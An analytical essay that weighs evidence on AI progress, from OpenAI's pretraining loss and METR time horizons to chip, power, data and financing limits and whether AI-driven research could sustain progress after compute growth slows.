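On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this on a fixed set of its own internal code that the models did not see in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists some of the values. Loss is the logarithm of "perplexity", and if the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, then

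average probability given to the correct next token = e^(−loss),

where a token is a word or piece of a word and the average is a geometric one.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% |

These steps look small, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI began getting solutions to long-open mathematical problems, one after another, once it switched to a model at about 0.76.

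Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. Standard scaling laws instead predict a curve that gradually flattens, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

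The early line may be too flat to be a fair baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had hardly better loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a backlog would produce this pattern. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI then had unused compute and could train one or two larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

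The backlog story seems likely to be at least half right. From GPT-3.5 to the recent model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. If OpenAI's researchers found improvements at a steady rate but the company used them late, 0.06 is a better estimate of the underlying pace than 0.022 or 0.156. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, also had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so some of the fall in 2026 returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

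Anthropic's loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, according to a curve its chief science officer published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The bend is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company without a backlog should show a smaller bend. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

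Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the tokenization change came in 2024, so it can't have produced a break in 2026. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov compared the loss of open models on code, web text and other material in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and the type of text made little difference to the results.

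If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, perhaps during 2027. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year well after that, without a larger jump in compute to explain it, the backlog was only part of the cause.

### Why loss and benchmark scores disagree

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index, MCI, shows a break in trend in early 2026, though both ought to if OpenAI's models had suddenly begun improving seven times as fast.

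Pretraining loss describes a model after its first stage of training, so it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (ECI). Ivanov measured the same effect across 19 open reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

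In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises, three METR researchers suggested how the trends might fit together. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use the long chains of reasoning they write before answering. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while loss reflects only the first. The balance between the two has shifted from one OpenAI model to another.

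On this account, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better reasoning, while loss hardly changed, and pretraining contributed more in 2026. The combined gains could have risen in a nearly straight line throughout. This is a hypothesis, and it would explain the whole discrepancy only if the gains from reasoning slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. Nobody has published data that separate the two contributions well enough to check.

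A forecaster looking for the start of a stall should wait until loss and benchmark scores flatten together, because loss alone can mislead. Judged only by the loss of OpenAI's models, AI seemed to have reached a plateau in late 2025, when reasoning models were in fact making large gains. By the same measure, progress now seems to have sped up sevenfold, which is also wrong.

### Time horizons, and why they are getting harder to measure

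METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to KIberblick, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

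The update's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that researchers have to pay people to do a task to establish that it takes a person 32 hours. Two attempts at each of fifty such tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, and a new model might complete most of the tasks by the time the experts had finished. When there are few very long tasks, a few successes or failures can also change a model's measured horizon substantially.

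*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact, even though some people failed, some tasks had few attempts and some had no successes. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individuals could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for an ordinary expert and might change the slope.

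Measuring progress by time horizons also assumes that each doubling represents roughly the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust the growth rate measured as older models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, but not to dismiss recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than half an hour.

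We can't tell from these checks whether horizons measured on tidy test tasks apply to ordinary work, and this uncertainty is the best argument for the opposing view.

### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against rapid progress. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well their agents do on real research work inside the companies. Naam converted the same models' ECI scores into the time horizons that METR's tests would imply, then compared these with the models' time horizons on the internal work, both at 80% success. The horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times the one on real work at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

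He also compared the companies' figures with the best horizon available on 1 September, which he reconstructed as 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons inside the companies are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

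OpenAI's own account is less bleak, though it doesn't contradict him. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post from which he drew the data, describes performance as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from the post that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, had announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can manage some tasks of that length under human direction and still fail one in five that take 12 minutes.

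Naam answers three replies in an addendum. One is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, which is true because his benchmark horizons are converted from a different score, and small errors in the conversion grow large on a logarithmic scale. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That might help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best horizon available, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, for which he matched the models.

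The remaining reply, that some real tasks are impossible, turns out to matter a great deal. A benchmark's designers throw out broken tasks, whereas a researcher may ask for something that needs a missing file or cannot work at all. If a share *s* of tasks is impossible, the success rate on tasks of length *t* is

success = (1 − s) ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *h* is the length at which an agent completes half of the possible tasks and *b* sets how quickly success falls with length. Suppose that without impossible tasks the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, which makes *b* about 0.86. Impossible tasks then shrink the measured horizons as follows.

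| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

If about a fifth of real tasks were impossible, that alone could produce nearly all of Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI. Comparisons of 80% horizons are fragile because an agent that can never score above 81% can fail only about 1% of tasks for other reasons and still reach 80%.

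OpenAI's figure for longer tasks shows that this can't be the whole explanation. On the same assumptions, a benchmark horizon 33 times as long as 12 minutes is 6.6 hours at 80% success and 33 hours at 50%. With 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's real 50% horizon is probably under three hours. The gap is still more than tenfold at 50% success, where impossible tasks make little difference, so Naam is right that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's abilities.

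Other evidence supports his view. KIberblick describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that puts coding agents in a simulated company. The best agents passed almost two-thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks.

If real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, Naam's discovery should push a forecast back by only about a year and a half, because that gap is five doublings at 3.6 months each. A long stall requires his other claim to be true, that the real horizon *grows* much more slowly. Starting at 12 minutes, an agent needs nearly ten doublings to reach a month of full-time work at 80% success. That takes about three years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about ten if they double once a year.

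His evidence for slower growth is much weaker than his evidence for the gap. It comes from one company over four months, and people choose which work to give their agents. As the agents improve, researchers give them messier jobs, so the success rate on tasks of a given length may rise slowly even if the agents are getting better quickly. In its September post, OpenAI says its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would remove this problem. Until a company publishes such a test, how fast AI is improving at real work is less certain than how fast it is improving on benchmarks, and it could be much slower.

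### Which stalls are still possible

A plateau is very hard to defend on these data. The only nearly flat series was OpenAI's loss before 2026, and the company's models were improving quickly by other means at the time. The data give little support for a slowdown either. Even METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic, 1.1, is a small acceleration, and nostalgebraist and gw, in their objections, offer explanations for why progress sped up. If both are right, the pace might return to roughly that of 2024 and 2025, which was not slow. Anyone who expects a slowdown has to expect it to start later, for a reason that has not yet affected the scores.

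AGI could still be many years away, but because progress has sped up, this is now true only if AGI is harder to reach than the same timeline implied a year ago. If progress continues at about twice its old pace and AGI is still ten years away, reaching it would take about twenty years at the old pace. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup for all developers, it would take fourteen. Naam's comparison is the best reason to think that much progress could remain, because it suggests that the abilities AI still lacks are concentrated in messy work, where benchmarks are least informative.

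None of this bears on an imposed halt, which could come while models are improving at record speed.

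## Could chips, power, data or money run short first?

If AI progress slows, the cause must be something that hasn't yet affected the scores, and a shortage of compute is the obvious candidate. Developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, attributes most of that growth to running more chips at once, and less to longer runs and faster chips. A dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so developers have had to multiply their spending on a frontier training run by about 2.5 a year.

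The largest training runs could grow much faster than the world's stock of AI chips because each used only a small share of it. In 2025, a frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of those chips while it lasted, and the stock was growing 2.3x a year. If the stock kept growing at that rate and runs kept growing 4.5x a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

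In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each input would allow by the end of the decade. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
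| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency here is the time a model takes to process each batch of data. Batches have to be processed one after another, and making them bigger stops helping beyond a certain size, so adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely.

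Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as large as Grok 4's, and developers would reach it during 2029 if training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from mid-2025. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first and chips second.

### Memory chips have been the tightest limit so far

Chip parts ran short before electricity did. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data. A few specialised factories join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced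 logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If logic runs short, they can outbid the companies that make chips for phones and PCs, but they already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Newer chips also need more of this memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. All three suppliers of the memory have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

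AI companies are short of computing power. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers hit usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand.

But computing capacity can grow very fast even when a shortage leaves customers waiting. Epoch AI reports that the world's new computing capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Some of that fall was inevitable, because companies first rushed to buy chips in 2023, after ChatGPT. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute grew 2.6x. The larger figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a finished model is answering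 requests.

The 2030 ceiling for chips is based on having about 100 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 available for training. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the stock grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027, though many companies will share the chips. The ceiling looks attainable, provided Taiwan's factories keep running.

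### Electricity

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI's central guess was that American data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The best-supplied company would have about 10 of those and could use 8 for a single run.

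Companies now plan to get there about three years early. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and that it expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. Construction plans often slip, though. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) notes that Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

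A company that plans ahead can mostly overcome limits on power by spending more. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. It also estimated that new gas or solar plants could be running three to five years after a decision to build them, so a developer who decides late may still have to wait.

### Training data

People have written somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public text. Developers' training sets have grown 2.7x a year, and in 2025 Epoch AI thought developers could plausibly use up this text before 2027.

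Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that the problem is worse than the usual calculations imply, because many frontier models are now "mixtures of experts". Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves compute, but the model needs more text for each parameter it uses. For a very sparse model, Nesov estimates that the best ratio is about 240 tokens per active parameter. Training compute is roughly

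compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens,

so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations calls for 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed at the time held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating text up to about five times does little harm, which stretches 40 trillion tokens to 200 trillion, or half of what the run needs. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Nesov expected around 2028, would need 1,400 trillion.

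Images, video and audio might expand the stock of training data tenfold, though nobody knows how much models would learn from them. Models can also generate their own data by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of reasoning.

In 2025 Nesov doubted that this kind of training created new abilities. He pointed to an experiment in which trained models did better than their untrained versions when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had up to several hundred. That suggested training only made a model more likely to find answers it could already reach. The doubt is much weaker now that OpenAI's models have begun solving long-open mathematical problems, which an untrained model would be unlikely to do in a few hundred tries. It still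 applies to work that no computer can check, where developers can't generate reliable training data as easily. If data holds AI back, it will probably be in the messy work where benchmarks already overstate AI's abilities.

### Why larger investments take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 Epoch AI article that compute growth would slow even if every input remained available. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase in compute would pay off, so they fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next increase. As the sums grow, each round of investment takes longer to turn into working computers.

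| Size of investment | What it requires | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

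On average, each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year between the decision to build and the compute's first use. Investors then see their returns later, which delays their next commitment. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho accounted for the longer waits and expected it around 2035.

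The five-year delay depends on each round waiting for the results of the previous one. If OpenAI kept placing its orders on the old schedule, a tenfold increase would take 3.9 years instead of 2.9, growth would fall from 2.2x to 1.8x a year, and the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive less than two years late.

Investors have been willing to pay before seeing returns. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much debt to the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of that debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and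 Google will cover part of the loss if the rent isn't paid.

OpenAI also planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so spending doesn't show the predicted slowdown. The slowdown has instead appeared in factories, because memory makers can't quickly expand production to meet orders they didn't foresee.

### From slower compute to slower progress

The best-known attempt to work out what a compute slowdown would do to AI's abilities is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that an AI's time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends only on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

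growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ.

The parameter *a* determines how much running more experiments speeds up progress, and *b* determines how much harder new ideas become to find as the methods improve.

Let *ε* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).

Algorithmic efficiency can grow steadily only if *E*ᵃ and *A*ᵇ rise equally fast, which means that *A* grows *a*/*b* times as fast as *E*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as the total, so

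growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *a*/*b*) × growth of research compute.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the ratio between their growth rates was roughly constant too. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

The derivation predicts that if algorithms don't change, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for models that had too little or too much data for their size raised this to 95%. But the largest models fell slightly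 below the line, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the team doesn't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the curve does flatten for large models, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% success comes seven years late instead of two.

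In the model, software alone cannot drive progress, because experimental compute is the only input to research. A million AI researchers would discover nothing extra without more chips. Adding human researchers as a second input changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI researchers can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, the forecast no longer holds from that point on.

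Progress in 2026 is evidence against strict proportionality between growth in compute and growth in the horizon. The horizon doubled about every seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Compute growth has not sped up nearly as much, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Something else must have contributed, perhaps AI's help with research, better reasoning training or a change in what the tests measure.

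The faster trend also shortens the delay. By Naam's reconstruction, the best 80% horizon on benchmarks was about 27 hours in September 2026, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours. At the current rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before OpenAI's growth was due to slow. Horizons are far shorter on real work inside OpenAI, where reaching one month would take about three years at that rate. A compute shortage from 2028 could therefore delay AI that companies would trust with a month of ordinary research.

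### After spending stops growing

Nesov's main argument is about money. GPT-4's training system, from 2022, had about 24,000 chips, and the system that OpenAI's partners were building in Texas for 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones. That is about 160 times the computing speed in four years, or 3.55x a year. Better chips account for about 1.4x of the yearly growth, and higher spending for the rest. If costs keep growing at 2.35x a year, a frontier training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then.

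Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4x a year. Training compute will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years, until about 2050.

Commenters on his post thought the slowdown would be milder. One said the same money would buy more chips if Nvidia cut its profit margins, but Nesov calculated that this would save less than three years of the 22. Another expected chip factories to keep expanding and put long-run growth at 1.56x a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. A third pointed out that progress lags behind compute because researchers take years to exhaust the ideas they can test on existing chips. If compute growth fell sharply by 2029, AI progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

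The $140 billion system no longer looks so implausible. Spread over five years, it costs $28 billion a year before electricity and interest. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, although much of that pays for serving customers. But the $770 billion system would cost more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend on all their capital projects in 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at $720 billion to $740 billion. Even if a developer could afford ten times as much as Nesov assumed, growth of 2.35x a year would use up the extra money in less than three years.

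Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who uses the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If the top two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. That is more than 5% of the world's output, which is hard to imagine unless AI is already making the economy grow much faster.

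Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that money, electricity, chip factories and the supply of researchers would all become hard to expand between about 2028 and 2032. By then, he thought, either AI would be good enough to fund its own growth and help with its own research, or progress would slow substantially. He considered the two outcomes about equally likely, though his estimate moved between 30% and 80% from day to day. He also allowed for mixed cases, such as a gradual slowdown or a conflict over Taiwan that delays progress by a few years.

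The estimated date when growth in inputs must slow seems well founded, give or take a few years. It is less clear that slower growth would produce a long stall. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 50% a year instead of tripling, progress that now takes two and a half years would take about seven. If AGI needed only that much more progress, it would still arrive within a decade of the slowdown.

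### How a fall in share prices would cut compute growth

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, so a fall in their share prices would have had little effect on construction. That is changing. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations has grown 23%. On those trends, spending overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

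A company that depends on outside money may find it harder to raise when markets fall. If Alphabet's share price halved, it would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same $85 billion, and existing shareholders would object. Lenders would ask for higher interest, as they already do when nobody guarantees the debt. In Anthropic's chip financing, they charge 8.5% on the part without Broadcom's guarantee, which is also repaid last, and 5.75% on most of the rest. A crash would also weaken the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, because their own finances depend on AI. With less money available, companies would order fewer chips, and memory makers would cancel factories due to open years later.

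Installed chips would keep running, so compute would continue to grow. The table assumes that the world's stock has been growing 2.5x a year, that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, and that nobody retires old chips.

| Yearly spending on AI chips | Growth of the stock in the first year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising on trend | 2.5x | 16x |
| Stays flat | 1.8x | 4.1x |
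| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4x | 2.6x |

A crash that permanently halved spending would thus bring Nesov's slow period forward by several years. A brief crash followed by recovery would set growth back by a year or two. Either could also reduce the wealth of the donors who fund AI safety research.

The most obvious kind of crash, in which investors discover that nobody will pay for AI, is much less likely than it looked in 2025 because revenue has grown so fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in about five months, from roughly $9 billion in December 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, and that OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February. Anthropic was earning more by May than it was spending on compute several months later. The industry as a whole is more exposed. If the assets bought with the four big companies' $730 billion of capital spending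 last five years, they cost about $146 billion a year, roughly twice the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of that spending serves other businesses, such as ordinary cloud computing and advertising, but much of it is a bet that AI revenue will keep growing very fast.

Smaller companies may already be short of money. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. These firms lack the cash flow of Amazon or Google, so lenders would probably cut them off first in a crash. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from other companies, so a crash could limit their growth even while their revenue was still rising.

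## Would AI that does AI research get past those limits?

AI systems that do research might use the chips companies already own to find better algorithms, so progress could continue after compute growth slows. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the next round of research. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that it could set off an "intelligence explosion".

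Preventing a stall would take much less than an intelligence explosion. Suppose spending on chips stops rising, so compute grows only 1.4x a year, and AGI still requires a million times more effective compute.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute growth | 1.3x | 23.7 |
| Stays the same | 3x | 9.6 |
| Doubles | 9x | 5.5 |
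| Triples | 27x | 3.8 |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does. If so, AI development stalls for a very long time. If AI instead doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, AGI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the slowdown. But AI would have to keep up the doubled pace for more than five years.

### Where the feedback loop could break

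In *Updates from METR report*, a post about METR's report on Anthropic, Tom Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He asks whether the whole loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate even if compute stays fixed.

AI might get better at benchmarks without adding much research labour, for example because people still have to check its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. If AI did nine-tenths of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would go ten times as fast, and a better AI could not make it faster. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so a chip shortage limits how many a company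 can have.

Extra labour might add little to total effort because researchers have to test their ideas. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a company with ten times as many ideas and the same chips would mostly have more ideas waiting to be tested.

Extra effort might also produce little extra capability, either because good ideas get harder to find or because new algorithms only pay off in larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which

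capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company can afford a bigger run. Real progress is less extreme, but the more it resembles this formula, the less AI researchers can do about a hardware slowdown.

### Can labour replace compute?

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If compute *K* and labour *L* are equally important at the start, a standard formula for research effort is

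effort = (½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)^(1/r), where r = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*.

At *σ* = 1 this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how much effort grows if labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| *σ* | Effort with 10x the labour | Effort with 1,000x the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8x | 2.0x |
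| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3x | 266x |

With complements, effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers a company runs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and they did. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

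But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may provide little information about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages. The second estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

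Runaway growth is more plausible if compute and labour are substitutes than if they are complements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, *φ* measures how existing progress affects the search for new ideas, and *λ* measures how well extra effort turns into discoveries. If compute and labour are substitutes, algorithms can improve explosively when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If they are complements, *φ* alone must be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

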